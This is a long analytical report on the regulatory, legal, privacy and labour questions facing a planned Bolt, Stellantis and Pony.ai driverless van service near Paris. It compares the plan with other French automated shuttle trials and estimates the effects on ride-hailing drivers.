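The regime applies to an "automated road transport system" (STRA in French), which includes the vehicles, the equipment for remote intervention, and the rules for operating and maintaining them, all within a predefined route or zone. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Cadre règlementaire national relatif aux conditions d'utilisation des véhicules automatisés* (2022) summarises the requirements. A zone would suit Bolt better than a fixed route, since passengers could travel between many addresses. But because the zone is predefined, Bolt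 could not add a neighbouring town just by changing the map in its app.

The system must be at least as safe overall as the existing service or a comparable one, given the traffic the organiser can reasonably expect in that zone. This requirement sets no fixed numerical limit like Stellantis's 10⁻⁸. For individual rides near Paris, the natural comparison would be a taxi or VTC on the same streets, so the partners would again need a local crash rate for human drivers.

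#### Three safety files

The applicants build up the evidence in three files, each more specific than the last.

| File | Who is responsible | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | Designer of the technical system | What the vehicles, equipment and control centre can do, and on which types of road |
| Preliminary safety file | Organiser of the service | The chosen streets, the planned service, the safety measures and the test programme |
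| Commissioning safety file | Organiser of the service | Test results, completed roadside installations, final operating rules and agreements with road managers |

In Paris, the designer could be the software developer, Stellantis or a joint team. The designer has to sign a declaration that the system meets the safety requirements. A company that controls only part of the system may be reluctant to do so, since Pony.ai does not build the brakes and Stellantis cannot see every decision the software makes.

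A state-approved assessor gives a favourable, conditionally favourable or unfavourable opinion on each file. According to STRMTG's *Mission de l'organisme qualifié agréé pour l'évaluation de la sécurité* (2025), these assessors cover seven technical fields, including cybersecurity, the road layout and the vehicles' behaviour in traffic. They must examine the design and the finished system as well as the paperwork.

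The assessor must be independent of the designer, the operator and the organiser. The person who signs the opinion cannot have helped design or build the system in the previous five years. Such an assessor could supply much of the safety evaluation the partners have promised. But the assessor would not judge punctuality, reliability or access for disabled passengers, so the Métropole would still need someone else to find out whether elderly residents can use the vans.

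STRMTG is the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, such as trams and metros. It examines applications from would-be assessors, approves them and publishes guidance. It does not decide whether a service may open.

#### Tests, opening and inspections

Before the service opens, the operator must drive the vehicles through the zone without passengers to record the streets, check the system and train staff. If the software does the driving, an assessor must first agree that the organiser has the risks to other people under control.

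The organiser then decides whether to open the service, based on the three files and the assessors' favourable opinions. The decision therefore belongs to a public transport authority or a company rather than the state. The state keeps control mainly by approving the assessors and through the prefect, its local representative.

Once the service opens, the operator must commission an outside safety audit every year. An auditor who finds a serious danger must tell the prefect immediately. The prefect can order a full safety review if there is serious doubt about how the operator manages risks. After an injury crash, the prefect can also send the operator's report to an assessor for an opinion. The prefect might not learn of a minor incident, such as a van driving into a closed lane without hitting anyone, until much later unless the operator reports it voluntarily.

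Any change that alters the safety assessment counts as a "substantial modification" and needs a new assessment before it goes into service. Expanding from five to 30 municipalities would surely qualify. The partners could reuse the design file if it already covered streets of that type, but they would need new evidence about the added streets. A major software update could also qualify. Waymo needed several updates for closed lanes alone, so the partners should agree with the assessor in advance which updates need a full review.

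#### Rules for remote staff

Remote staff may switch the system on or off, order it to carry out or stop a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre it proposes, and change the route or stops. If they do not respond to a request for approval, the van must stop safely on its own. Pony.ai or Bolt could provide remote assistance in this way without anyone steering the van remotely.

Each assistant must meet the same medical standard as a bus or lorry driver, have regular medical checks, and complete at least four days' training. The training covers the technology, the streets where the vehicles will run, how to respond to the police and emergency services, and how to stay alert in a control room. Assistants must also practise handling breakdowns and incidents. The four days are shorter than a bus driver's training, but the ministry calls them a minimum that operators should adapt to their system.

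The organiser has to show that staff can intervene as the system's conditions of use require. The ministry's summary gives no maximum number of vehicles per assistant. Bolt would want each assistant to supervise many vans, but the assessor would ask what would happen if a sudden storm stopped ten at once.

### European and United Nations approval

The French safety files deal with a service in a particular place. The vehicle needs its own approval, which comes mostly from European rules.

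Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how an EU country can approve the driving system of a fully automated vehicle. The manufacturer explains how the system should respond to normal traffic, dangerous situations and faults. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and checks its claims with documents, simulations, track tests and driving on public roads. The regulation gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is ten times higher than Stellantis's figure, but the two figures measure different things.

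Other EU countries then accept the approval of the vehicle type, though they can still decide where and how a service may run. If the partners switched from Pony.ai to Wayve after the approval, they would have to submit new evidence to the authority.

The regulation, as adopted in 2022, covers only small series. For passenger cars, a category that includes vans with up to eight passenger seats, the limit is 1,500 vehicles of each type a year across the EU. This would not affect a trial with 33 vans, or even a fleet of several hundred, but it would constrain Bolt's goal of 100,000 vehicles by 2035. Reaching that goal would take about ten approved types, each selling 1,500 vehicles a year. In March 2025 the European Commission said it wanted to allow unlimited series, starting with automated parking. If it does so for passenger services too, the limit will be lifted before Bolt is likely to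 reach it.

*Fin du Far West de la conduite autonome* (Baut, 2026) reports that in June countries approved a common UN framework for automated driving, including for cars without a steering wheel. A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after its adoption, so manufacturers may be able to use the framework in 2027.

The UN administers two agreements on vehicle rules. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the same regulation, including EU members, accept each other's approvals. China has joined only the 1998 agreement, under which countries write the common rules into their own laws but do not recognize each other's approvals. Pony.ai's permission to operate in Guangzhou therefore will not count as a European approval, although the company could use some of the same test evidence.

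Under the UN rules a company can show that a vehicle is fit for the road, but it still needs permission to carry passengers on a given street, so the headlines about worldwide legalisation are exaggerated. Kapela reports that companies told the October conference there is no suitable UN standard for shuttles with fewer than ten places and standing passengers. A Stellantis van in which everyone sits should avoid that problem.

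#### The declaration on cross-border testing

On 8 June 2026, a group of European transport ministers signed a joint declaration on large cross-border test areas. Travel Tomorrow (2026) lists France among 17 signatories. Reuters' *Bolt, Stellantis, Pony.ai to launch autonomous vehicle test program in Luxembourg* and The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026) both give 18. Eighteen is probably right, since Spain, Portugal, Slovakia and Norway joined in September and brought the total to 22.

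The Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026) sets out its signatories' aims to agree on minimum criteria for using the test areas and to coordinate their permits. They will also "strive for mutual recognition of approvals". The EU is offering €20 million for the digital infrastructure. But the document is a statement of intent, so Bolt can't yet use its Luxembourg permit to drive in Paris.

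The French rules may help Bolt sooner, because STRMTG's guide lets an assessor take account of suitable reports by other independent evaluators. If Bolt and Pony.ai commissioned a good independent assessment in Luxembourg, a French assessor could accept parts of it and concentrate on what differs in Paris, above all the van and the streets. The companies would have to arrange that assessment while the Luxembourg trial is still running.

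### How the 2028 date fits

There is no official timetable for a safety assessment. STRMTG lets each assessor set its own deadlines, and too few French projects have got far enough to give a useful average. The partners can still work backwards from their launch date.

If each of the three files took six months to prepare and assess, and the tests without passengers took another three, completing the steps one after another would take 21 months. These durations are guesses for illustration. On this schedule, the partners would have to choose a driving system by the end of March 2027 to open under the permanent regime on the last day of 2028. They could save time by preparing some files in parallel, but a single unfavourable opinion could easily cancel that saving. They would also need an approved vehicle a year before Stellantis expects to start production.

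An experiment is more realistic. Bolt's year of tests in Luxembourg should end in late November 2027. If the partners applied in January 2028 and waited six months for an answer, they would still have half a year for local tests before the end of 2028. Bolt's long wait for its Luxembourg permit is a reason not to plan for a much faster answer. To prepare the application, the partners would need a driving system and a list of streets by about the middle of 2027.

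The government's promised single point of contact could save some weeks of letters between offices. The planned national approval framework could matter more if it lets France approve a small fleet for its own roads without waiting for Europe-wide approval. EU law allows such national approvals for ordinary vehicles in small numbers. But a framework that arrives in June 2027 would leave little time to design a van around it.

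The legal timetable looks tightest for the expansion. A commercial service in 2030 would have to use the permanent regime, with files covering streets in about 30 municipalities and a production van that differs from the trial vehicles. The partners would have to start the design file during the trial, before they know its results, and so pay for work on an expansion they have only promised to consider.

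### Who can authorise a paid service

Several public bodies have a role, and their powers depend partly on whether the vans carry strangers together or work like taxis.

| Body | During an experiment | In a permanent service |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The transport minister authorises it | Approves assessors; the prefect can order a safety review |
| Île-de-France Mobilités | May give an opinion | Decides on the opening if it organises the service |
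| Municipalities and départements | May give an opinion on traffic and roads | Make agreements about the roads they manage |
| Métropole du Grand Paris | Coordinates the partners | No general power to open the service |
| Bolt | Could hold the authorisation | Might be the organiser of individual rides |

Île-de-France Mobilités's role includes organising on-demand services. If the Paris vans followed set routes or picked up several passengers as a form of public transport, the authority would normally have to organise the service or delegate that power, for instance to the Métropole. Kapela notes that its preference for shared vehicles follows national policy. It might welcome a service that took people to its stations at night, but would have less reason to support one that competed with its buses.

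The regime also covers private services and "public individual" transport, the legal category that includes taxis and VTC. On the most natural reading, the company that sets up such a service is its organiser, so Bolt could itself decide to open the service once the assessors had given favourable opinions. Idrac expected local authorities to be the main decision-makers, but she was thinking largely of public transport.

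Mayors have limited formal power over a service, but it would be hard to run one against their wishes. They generally control traffic and parking in their towns, while the départements own many of the larger roads. The commissioning file must include the organiser's agreements with road managers. If a mayor refused to reserve a pick-up point outside a station, for example, passengers might have to walk several streets to meet the van.

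The government has said explicitly that the state does not approve each new automated delivery service for goods. Under the version of the rules submitted to the European Commission, the organiser informs the prefect of its decision before starting the service. Unlike an experiment, the service needs no ministerial permit or equivalent.

The Métropole could still help by bringing these bodies together. Otherwise, a company that wanted to cross five towns would have to negotiate with five mayors, at least one département and the transport authority. But the partners' plan to involve "competent authorities" later is risky. If they design the trial as a shared service, they may need an authority that is not yet among them to open the permanent version.

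### Can a driverless car be a VTC?

As the law stands, a driverless van almost certainly cannot operate as a VTC (*voiture de transport avec chauffeur*, or "transport car with driver"). A VTC driver must hold a professional card, which involves a check for certain criminal convictions and either an exam or suitable experience. A driverless van has nobody who could hold the card.

The argument that a remote assistant is the driver seems weak, because under the permanent regime an assistant gives instructions to the system that drives, perhaps for several vans at once. Tabarot's term "VTA" also suggests a separate category.

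The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022 it has treated this requirement as met when an automated system complies with national rules, and the Ministère de la Transition écologique (2024) lists the decree that published the change in France. So a van can legally move without a human driver, but VTC law still requires a licensed professional.

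During the trial, Bolt might be able to put a VTC driver in the front seat as the safety operator and sell the trip as an ordinary ride. The partners would still need the experimental authorisation, and they should check with the ministry that the authorisation allows them to charge a fare. This arrangement would work well for 33 vans, but it would not help a service meant to run without drivers.

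For a driverless commercial service, it would be safest for Parliament or the government to define the VTA properly. They would have to decide who may run one, whether it must be booked in advance like a VTC, where it can wait, and whether a town can limit the number. Otherwise, a company could get a favourable opinion from every assessor without knowing how it may sell rides.

### Who is liable for a crash

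If a self-driving van injures a cyclist, the cyclist can be compensated without anyone finding the error in the software. Under a 1985 French law known as the Badinter law, the insurer of a motor vehicle involved in a crash must compensate injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers in almost every case. An exception applies if the victim's own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the crash. Victims under 16 or over 70 lose their claim only if they deliberately sought the injury.

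The law places this liability on the driver or the "keeper", the person who has the use and control of the vehicle. If the van were empty, the keeper would be liable, and that would probably be the company that runs the fleet. The partners have not named that company, but they must insure the vans before driving them, so the cyclist would know whom to ask for compensation.

The insurer could then try to recover the cost from Stellantis or the software developer. A new EU directive on defective products makes this easier, because it explicitly treats software as a product and covers defects that a developer introduces in an update. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products sold after that date, which would include the Paris vans. If the maker is outside the EU, a claimant can seek compensation from its importer or European representative.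 Bolt and Stellantis would do well to agree in their contracts who pays when each company blames the other's equipment.

Criminal liability is different because a court has to find fault. In an experiment, the company that holds the authorisation pays any fines for traffic offences committed while the system is driving. If someone is hurt, that company can be prosecuted for a fault in how it used the system. A safety operator is not liable for the system's normal driving, but could be for ignoring a request to take over.

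Automobile Club's *La voiture autonome arrive dans le code de la route* explains that, under the permanent rules, a driver can avoid criminal liability if the system was working within its conditions of use. The manufacturer can then be prosecuted for a death or injury if investigators establish that it was at fault. The June 2021 decree, which lesvoitures.fr (2024) reproduces, also defines offences for which remote staff can be personally responsible. A remote assistant who approved a turn into a closed street might have to explain the decision in court, so the control room needs to keep an accurate record of what was on the assistant's screen.

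Investigators also need to know whether a person or the automated system was driving. A separate ordinance of April 2021 gives the police and insurers access to recorded data about whether the system was active. The data should settle this common dispute quickly, but it will not always show why the software failed to give way.

### Cameras on public streets

A van with a dozen cameras films thousands of people who are not Bolt customers. Their faces and number plates are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, even if nobody tries to identify them. The companies therefore need a valid legal ground for using the footage, most likely a legitimate interest in driving safely. They do not need consent from every passer-by, which would be impossible to get.

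The companies must then limit what data they collect and keep. The driving computer needs images of a pedestrian for a few seconds, and there is usually no reason to store that person's face for a year. Engineers who want pictures of difficult junctions for training could blur faces and number plates first. The companies must also tell people who is filming and how to exercise their rights, for example with a notice and a web address on the side of the van.

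Systematic, large-scale filming of public places requires a formal assessment of privacy risks before it begins. The partners would have to decide which companies control the recordings, how long each keeps them and who can watch video from the cameras inside the cabin. The data protection authority, the CNIL, can investigate and impose fines.

The evaluators may need more recordings than the companies would otherwise keep, particularly to study near misses. Privacy law permits this if the partners define the purpose in advance, restrict access and delete the files when the work is done. Collecting everything and deciding later how to use it would be harder to justify.

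Pony.ai would need particular care with data transfers, because letting engineers in China view identifiable images would count as sending the data abroad, even if the servers were in France. The EU has not recognised Chinese privacy law as offering equivalent protection, so the companies would need contractual safeguards and evidence that these work in practice. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely over such access by staff in China.

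### Bolt's case for lighter rules

Bolt reasonably complains about the amount of work. A company must deal with vehicle approval, three safety files, several technical assessors and local road agreements before it can sell a ride. Idrac accepts that learning to use the permanent regime has a "significant" entry cost. A start-up might spend much of its budget on a service that covers a few square kilometres.

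The state has good reason to examine the streets as well as the van. In French experiments, other road users often misunderstood why an automated vehicle kept a large safety margin or slowed near roadworks. Some protested or broke traffic rules to get around it. Idrac's report warns that this difference in behaviour can create critical situations even when the automated vehicle obeys every rule. A van that is safe on a test track could provoke dangerous overtaking on a narrow suburban street, and a European vehicle approval would not reveal that risk.

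The independent assessor is also worth keeping, because Pony.ai publishes little about its crashes and the partners have a commercial interest in a successful trial. An assessor can examine confidential evidence without revealing it to competitors. If the government dropped this step to save time, mayors would have to rely largely on what the companies told them.

France could cut repetition further. Idrac proposed that companies build up safety evidence in stages, reusing what they had already proved when they extended a service, and that France link this work more closely to European vehicle approval. For Bolt, this could mean one thorough assessment of the van and its software, followed by a shorter one for each new group of streets. An assessor might need only a few weeks for a town with the same kinds of junction as its neighbour, and longer for one with a tramway or a stadium.

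## Other driverless services tested or planned in France

Stellantis joined a second French plan, with Wayve and Nvidia, on the day it announced the Bolt project. The government supports this plan, but it has no launch date, fleet size or city yet. Île-de-France Mobilités wants shuttles running at Paris-Saclay in early 2028 but has not yet chosen a vehicle. Automated minibuses already carry passengers in a few places. French projects have often started roughly on time but with an operator aboard, and hardly any have clearly gone on to run without one.

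### The plan with Wayve, Nvidia and Uber

The second plan resembles the Bolt project in its equipment. Stellantis would again supply a vehicle on its L4-Ready Platform, with Nvidia's Hyperion computer and sensors. Wayve's AI Driver software would drive the vehicle, and passengers would presumably book through Uber.

Uber's role is the least clear. Kapela lists it as a full partner that will contribute its ride-hailing network. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Stellantis*, a summary of the companies' statement, names only Wayve, Nvidia, Stellantis and the French government. Popa (2026), in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars*, attributes the claim that Uber is involved to the French trade press. Uber is probably involved, since it already has an agreement with Wayve and Stellantis, but nobody has published what it would do in France.

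The companies promise to work with the government on deploying driverless vehicles in France and then across the EU. Tabarot, the transport minister, said France would adapt its rules to speed this up while staying strict on safety and control of data. Local transport companies would lead the talks with unions and city authorities, but the partners have not named those companies. The only launch date Popa gives for Wayve and Stellantis is 2028 in North America, for the hands-free system they showed on a Fiat 500e and a Maserati Grecale in Turin in October.

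Kapela calls the Bolt project the more concrete of the two, which seems right because it has a year, an area and a maximum number of towns. The Wayve plan has better political support because the national government, rather than the Métropole, writes the rules.

#### Driving without a detailed map

Wayve trains one neural network to turn sensor readings into driving decisions, an approach called end-to-end learning. The software does not need a precise map of each street in advance. Nourie Boraie, who handles Wayve's European policy, told the October conference that the software adapts to a new city as a professional driver would. Wayve has tested it in 500 cities, according to Kapela, and 140,000 people have registered for its London service with Uber.

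Those numbers are less impressive than they look. People who have registered have not necessarily taken a ride, and the London service, which opened in September 2026, has a safety driver in every car. Tests in 500 cities can show that the software handles unfamiliar streets under supervision, but not that it could drive there unsupervised.

If the approach works, it would still make adding municipalities to a service like Bolt's easier, because Wayve could skip much of the mapping. It could not skip the French safety files, and the assessors might find a single network harder to examine. If a van misreads a police officer's signal, engineers cannot simply check whether a separate perception program detected the officer, so they would have to rely more on repeated tests and simulations.

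Boraie also promised a "sovereign" AI solution. That description is generous, since the software is British and the computer and booking app are American. But the solution would avoid a difficulty the Bolt partners face with Pony.ai, because EU rules bar Pony.ai's Chinese parent from the ADACities grant.

### Why Stellantis supplies both camps

Stellantis announced the Luxembourg trial with Bolt and Pony.ai on 8 June 2026. Nine days later it announced a partnership with Wayve and Uber, Bolt's largest competitor. Stellantis (2026) describes that agreement as a non-binding memorandum to explore driverless taxis in Europe, North America and elsewhere. Later contracts would cover licences, production and vehicle purchases. Each company remains free to work with others.

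Stellantis is adding partners rather than replacing them. It did much the same in October 2025, when it presented a deal with Nvidia, Uber and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn as an addition to its work with Pony.ai.

This makes sense for a company that sells vehicles, because a van that can accept a driving system costs about the same to design whether one customer buys it or four. If the design work cost €100 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add €20,000 to the cost of each van if Stellantis sold 5,000 of them, but €5,000 if it sold 20,000. Stellantis also doesn't know which developer will get European approval first, or whether governments will accept Chinese software, so working with both Pony.ai and Wayve protects it against choosing the wrong one.

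Vincke of Stellantis gave a related reason at the conference, saying that the carmaker, the technology supplier and the ride-hailing company must all be able to make money as fleets grow. A carmaker with only one possible customer would be in a weak position to negotiate its share.

Larger orders from Uber could make Bolt's vans cheaper, but Uber could also take most of the early vehicles. Bolt would be wise to ask for a guaranteed number of vans for Paris. It has little basis for objecting to the arrangement in principle, since it has its own plans with Lucid and other manufacturers.

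### The regional shuttles at Paris-Saclay

Île-de-France Mobilités presented a plan on 10 September 2026 for small buses carrying eight to 12 passengers. People would book them on demand and pay with Navigo, the Paris region's ordinary travel card. Kapela gives the first quarter of 2028 as the start date. The article mentions about 20 vehicles at that point, but later describes a slower rollout, which is more believable, with a first vehicle in early 2028 and a fleet that grows past 20 during 2028 and 2029.

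Pécresse, the authority's president, wants the shuttles mainly for the outer suburbs, where about two million people have few buses. She mentioned night workers, elderly people and young workers who cannot afford a car. The 100 shuttles planned for 2030 would be one for every 20,000 of those residents, so they could serve only selected places. The first area, Paris-Saclay, is also denser than the areas she has in mind. The authority chose it partly for the nearby research institutes, including Vedecom, which specialises in automated vehicles.

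Pécresse opposes robotaxis because she does not want to add cars to crowded roads. The authority says Californian robotaxis carry an average of 0.73 passengers, with two people or fewer on 90% of trips. An average below one must include driving with nobody aboard, which is a fair criticism of robotaxis. The 90% figure is weaker evidence against them, because most trips in ordinary cars and taxis also carry one or two people.

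Île-de-France Mobilités has not yet chosen an operator or a vehicle. It planned to decide by the end of 2026 how to select them, and to invite bids in 2027. It would like a single supplier, preferably European, to provide both the vehicle and the software. Kapela speculates that Renault is a likely candidate, but Renault's partner for automated shuttles is the Chinese company WeRide. The regional authority could therefore face the same argument about Chinese software as the Métropole.

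The schedule is even tighter than Bolt's. A public tender for an unfamiliar vehicle can easily take most of a year. Even if a supplier were in place on 1 January 2027, the illustrative 21 months of safety files and tests used above for the permanent legal regime would end in late September 2028. An early 2028 start therefore probably means an experiment with an operator aboard.

The €20 million annual budget is supposed to cover the vehicles, their maintenance and a remote supervision centre. With 100 shuttles, that is €200,000 per shuttle, or about €46 per hour of service if each runs 12 hours a day. An operator in every shuttle, at an assumed €25 an hour, would add about €11 million a year, so the plan for 2030 only really works if the shuttles run without operators by then.

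The table compares the three plans.

| | Bolt project | Wayve project | Regional shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Up to five municipalities north-west of Paris | Not announced | Paris-Saclay |
| Start | 2028 | Not announced | First quarter of 2028 |
| First fleet | Up to 33 | Not announced | About 20 |
| Driving system | Perhaps Pony.ai | Wayve | To be chosen after a tender |
| Public body | Métropole du Grand Paris | French government | Île-de-France Mobilités |

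Clichy's separate bid, for short everyday trips, is closer to Bolt's area. Olivier reports that rides with nobody at the wheel will come later. The Bolt partners have disclosed less than this about staffing.

### Minibuses already carrying passengers

#### The Drôme

The shuttles in the Drôme, in south-east France, are the closest French precedent for a Chinese driving system on public roads. They run on a 3.3-kilometre route between Valence's high-speed rail station and a business park where 3,000 people work, and also serve a car park and a group of restaurants. WeRide supplies the driving technology for several six-metre minibuses with eight places each (WeRide, 2025). The French transport company beti operates them, with Renault and the insurer Macif as partners.

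The first phase of the minibus project was due to run on weekdays from 10 March to 19 April 2025, with a second from July. WeRide called the project its first "fully driverless commercial" minibus deployment in Europe, but the Renault text in The Automag describes the spring phase as an experiment and gives July only as a target for commercial service.

It is unclear whether the shuttles have ever carried passengers without company staff aboard. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, WeRide and beti obtained a driverless permit for speeds of up to 40 km/h. But in September 2026 Kapela wrote that no shuttle or robotaxi had yet run without an operator aboard under the French law that allows driverless operation. Both accounts could be true if the companies had permission to remove the operator but did not use it. In that case, WeRide's "fully driverless" would describe what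 the software was designed to do. This is a guess, because the companies do not appear to have published passenger numbers or safety results for the July phase.

WeRide and beti received the permit under the 2019 PACTE law and the experimental regime, so "commercial" did not mean that the shuttles had been approved under the permanent regime. They got it in three months, a French record for such a permit, which is encouraging for the Paris partners. But their application covered one short route, and the ministries would have much more to examine in a service with many possible pick-up points across five municipalities.

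#### The A10 motorway and Châteauroux

Two electric minibuses have carried passengers along the A10 motorway south of Paris since March 2026. They covered 40,000 kilometres in six months, at up to 90 km/h, according to Caradisiac's *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (2026). That is about 110 kilometres a day for each vehicle. VINCI Autoroutes' *Navette autonome sur autoroute* presents the service as a world first, but VINCI runs the motorway and leads the project, so it has an interest in promoting it. Motorway driving is fast but fairly orderly, with no pedestrians or roundabouts, so the trial gives the Bolt partners little evidence of how driverless vehicles would perform on a suburban high street.

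The service in Châteauroux, a town in central France, is a more useful example for the Bolt partners. *Renault fait rouler ses premiers minibus autonomes électriques en France* (Ficca, 2026) reports that two Renault minibuses took their first passengers there on 2 December 2026, after three years of development. According to Motorionline's *Renault Mach2*, the transport company Keolis is a partner, and the minibuses are part of the town's ordinary public transport network. The Bolt partners want that kind of integration but have not yet arranged it.

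Neither the A10 operators nor Renault has made clear whether an employee rides in the vehicles. Caradisiac describes the A10 minibuses as "sans chauffeurs" (without drivers), but companies often use such words for vehicles that carry a safety operator.

### The trials in Rouen and Paris-Saclay

In June 2018, the transport company Transdev, Renault and the local authorities launched a service in Rouen much like the one Bolt proposes. They called it Europe's first on-demand service with autonomous cars on open roads. Four electric Renault Zoes drove on about ten kilometres of road in a business and university district south of the city. Passengers used a smartphone to book trips between 17 stops.

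The partners showed that they could connect an app, a control centre and automated cars, but they did not remove the safety operator. The project was a temporary experiment that received public money, and it did not lead to a permanent driverless service. A safety operator costs as much as a driver, and an automated car costs more than a conventional one, so a transport authority had little reason to keep paying.

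Transdev also planned a shuttle, i-Cristal, with the French manufacturer Lohr. They first worked with the American software company Torc, then turned to Mobileye in 2021 and aimed to have the shuttle in public transport networks by 2023. It does not appear to have entered regular driverless service in France that year. The Bolt partners could similarly lose time if they prepare for Pony.ai and later have to change developer.

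In May 2019, Renault, Transdev and several research institutes announced a trial at Paris-Saclay, with on-demand cars on the campus by day and an automated shuttle from Massy station by night. That autumn, Renault tested two prototypes of the cars with about 100 invited users for less than four weeks, again with an operator aboard. The trial was a reasonable success as research, because Renault learned how people booked and shared the cars, but it did not give residents a lasting service. Île-de-France Mobilités is now promising on-demand vehicles in the same area for 2028.

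In 2021 EasyMile, a manufacturer in Toulouse, announced that it had permission to run its shuttle with nobody aboard on a few hundred metres of public road at a medical campus. If it used that permission, Kapela's statement is too broad. Either way, a slow shuttle on such a short route is much more limited than a taxi service.

### Announced dates and what happened

| Project | Announced start | What happened | Operator removed? |
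|---|---|---|---|
| Rouen | 2018 | Trial began in 2018 | No |
| Paris-Saclay cars | 2019 | Short trial in autumn 2019 | No |
| Drôme | March 2025, then July 2025 | Results of the July phase unclear | Permitted, but unclear in practice |
| Châteauroux | 2026 | First passengers on 2 December 2026 | Unclear |

Most of these dates were easy to keep because the companies announced them when the vehicles were nearly ready. WeRide published its plan for the Drôme 11 days before the first runs. A company that announces a test so close to its start usually already has its permit. The list also leaves out projects that companies quietly dropped before testing a vehicle, so it probably makes French announcements look more reliable than they are.

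Châteauroux is the fairest comparison because Renault set its date well in advance and had to develop an automated minibus for a real network. Renault took three years to put two vehicles into service. The same period from the Bolt announcement would end in October 2029, but the Bolt partners have only 14 to 26 months, depending on when in 2028 they start, and want a larger fleet. They can save time by using software that already drives vehicles in other cities, but Stellantis still has to finish the van and the partners have to find towns for the service.

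The old trials are a much poorer guide to what the software can do. Many shuttles of that period followed a fixed path at little more than walking or cycling speed. When a parked van blocked the path, they stopped and an operator had to drive around it. Pony.ai's cars now work without an operator in China, and they began doing so in Zagreb on 10 September 2026, the day Pécresse presented the regional shuttles (San Vicente, 2026, *À Zagreb, des robotaxis roulent sans personne à bord*). Rouen's experience therefore does not prove that services near Paris will always need an operator.

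Better software does not shorten public tenders, though, or make mayors more willing to give up parking spaces, so those delays are likely to be much the same in 2028 as they were in 2018. A few Bolt vans with safety operators could plausibly be on the road by the end of 2028, particularly if the partners begin in one or two towns. They seem less likely to start with 33 vans in five towns, and even less likely to start without operators aboard.

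## Effects on ride-hailing drivers, public transport and traffic

The Bolt trial's 33 vans would barely change transport in the Paris region, though they could take a noticeable share of ride-hailing (VTC) trips in the five municipalities. A fleet of about 1,000 would affect drivers' work long before it affected public transport as a whole. The vans could help people reach stations or get home late, as the partners hope, but small numbers of scattered passengers are the most expensive to serve. Empty driving is also a concern, since Waymo's cars in California now cover nearly half their distance without a passenger.

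### How many rides a fleet could provide

Waymo's cars completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo says little about where its cars are, but Bloomberg counted more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). That is at most about 24 rides per car per day. September was a record month, and with the same number of cars, the average for July and August would be closer to 20.

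VTC drivers completed more than 17 million platform rides in France between 1 September and 26 October 2024, according to *Les taxis et VTC*, the government's annual report on the trade (Simon, 2026). Of these rides, 74% began in Île-de-France, or about 225,000 a day. People made 4,167 million public transport trips in the region in 2023, or 11.4 million a day, according to CCI Paris Île-de-France's *Chiffres-clés de la région Île-de-France 2025-2026* (2025).

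The table applies Waymo's 24 rides a day to fleets of different sizes.

| Vans | Rides per day | Compared with platform VTC rides | Compared with public transport trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 800 | 0.4% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 2,400 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 24,000 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 120,000 | 53% | 1.1% |

A fleet of 1,000 is plausible, since Waymo already has more cars than that around San Francisco, in an area slightly larger than the Métropole. Waymo also plans to grow from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Five thousand vans would be 5% of the 100,000 that Bolt wants by 2035.

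The vans could have a larger effect locally than the regional comparison suggests. About 106,000 platform rides a day begin in Île-de-France outside Paris. If all of them began in the Métropole's 129 suburban municipalities and were spread evenly, five municipalities would have about 4,100 rides a day in total. Thirty-three busy vans could then take nearly a fifth of those rides. The real share depends on which towns take part, because some, such as Neuilly-sur-Seine on the western edge of Paris, have far more rides than most suburbs. Drivers who usually wait for work in a quieter town could notice the effect within weeks.

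### The drivers and their earnings

More than 71,000 drivers completed at least 100 rides and worked at least 20 days on VTC platforms in France in 2024. About three-quarters had received their professional card in Île-de-France, so the region has roughly 54,000 of them. It also has 22,400 taxis.

A van that passengers book in the Bolt app would compete most directly with VTC drivers, who can only take advance bookings. Taxi drivers would still have their ranks and street customers, since only they may wait or cruise for passengers in the street, but some have more money at stake. Owners can sell a taxi licence issued before October 2014, in some areas for a large sum, and a cheap driverless service could reduce its value.

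Ride-hailing (VTC) drivers received an average of €17.20 per ride in autumn 2024, and about €16 in Paris and its inner suburbs. At the €17.20 average, the year's 100 million rides come to roughly €24,000 per active driver, before paying for the car, fuel, insurance and tax. Insee, the national statistics office, puts the average income of self-employed taxi and VTC drivers at €1,530 a month, excluding those in the simplified micro-enterprise scheme.

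Hourly earnings are harder to estimate. Simon calculates that drivers take in an average of €38 per hour of service, counted from when they accept a ride until the passenger gets out. They averaged 3.9 such hours per working day. But in a text published by the Assemblée nationale in 2025, a member of parliament cites studies by unions and driver groups that put the working day at 10 to 12 hours. Unpaid waiting explains some of the gap, and Simon's average also includes many people who drive for only an hour or two. A driver who takes in €148 during 3.9 hours of service but spends ten hours at work earns less than €15 an hour before costs. The member of parliament concludes that many drivers earn less than the hourly minimum wage.

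Ride-hailing drivers in France were already getting fewer rides and lower rates without any robotaxis on the roads. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of active drivers grew by 27%, average rides per working day fell by about one, to 7.5, and payment per kilometre fell by 7%. Drivers would therefore find it hard to absorb a further loss of work.

### What the vans would do to drivers' work

At 24 rides a day, one van would do as many rides as about three drivers on an average working day. The trial fleet would match the daily rides of about 105 drivers, and 1,000 vans would match those of 3,200. Some passengers would not otherwise have booked a car, so drivers would probably lose fewer rides than the vans provided. But if van rides were cheaper, Bolt might have to lower fares for rides with a driver, and drivers would then earn less on the rides they kept.

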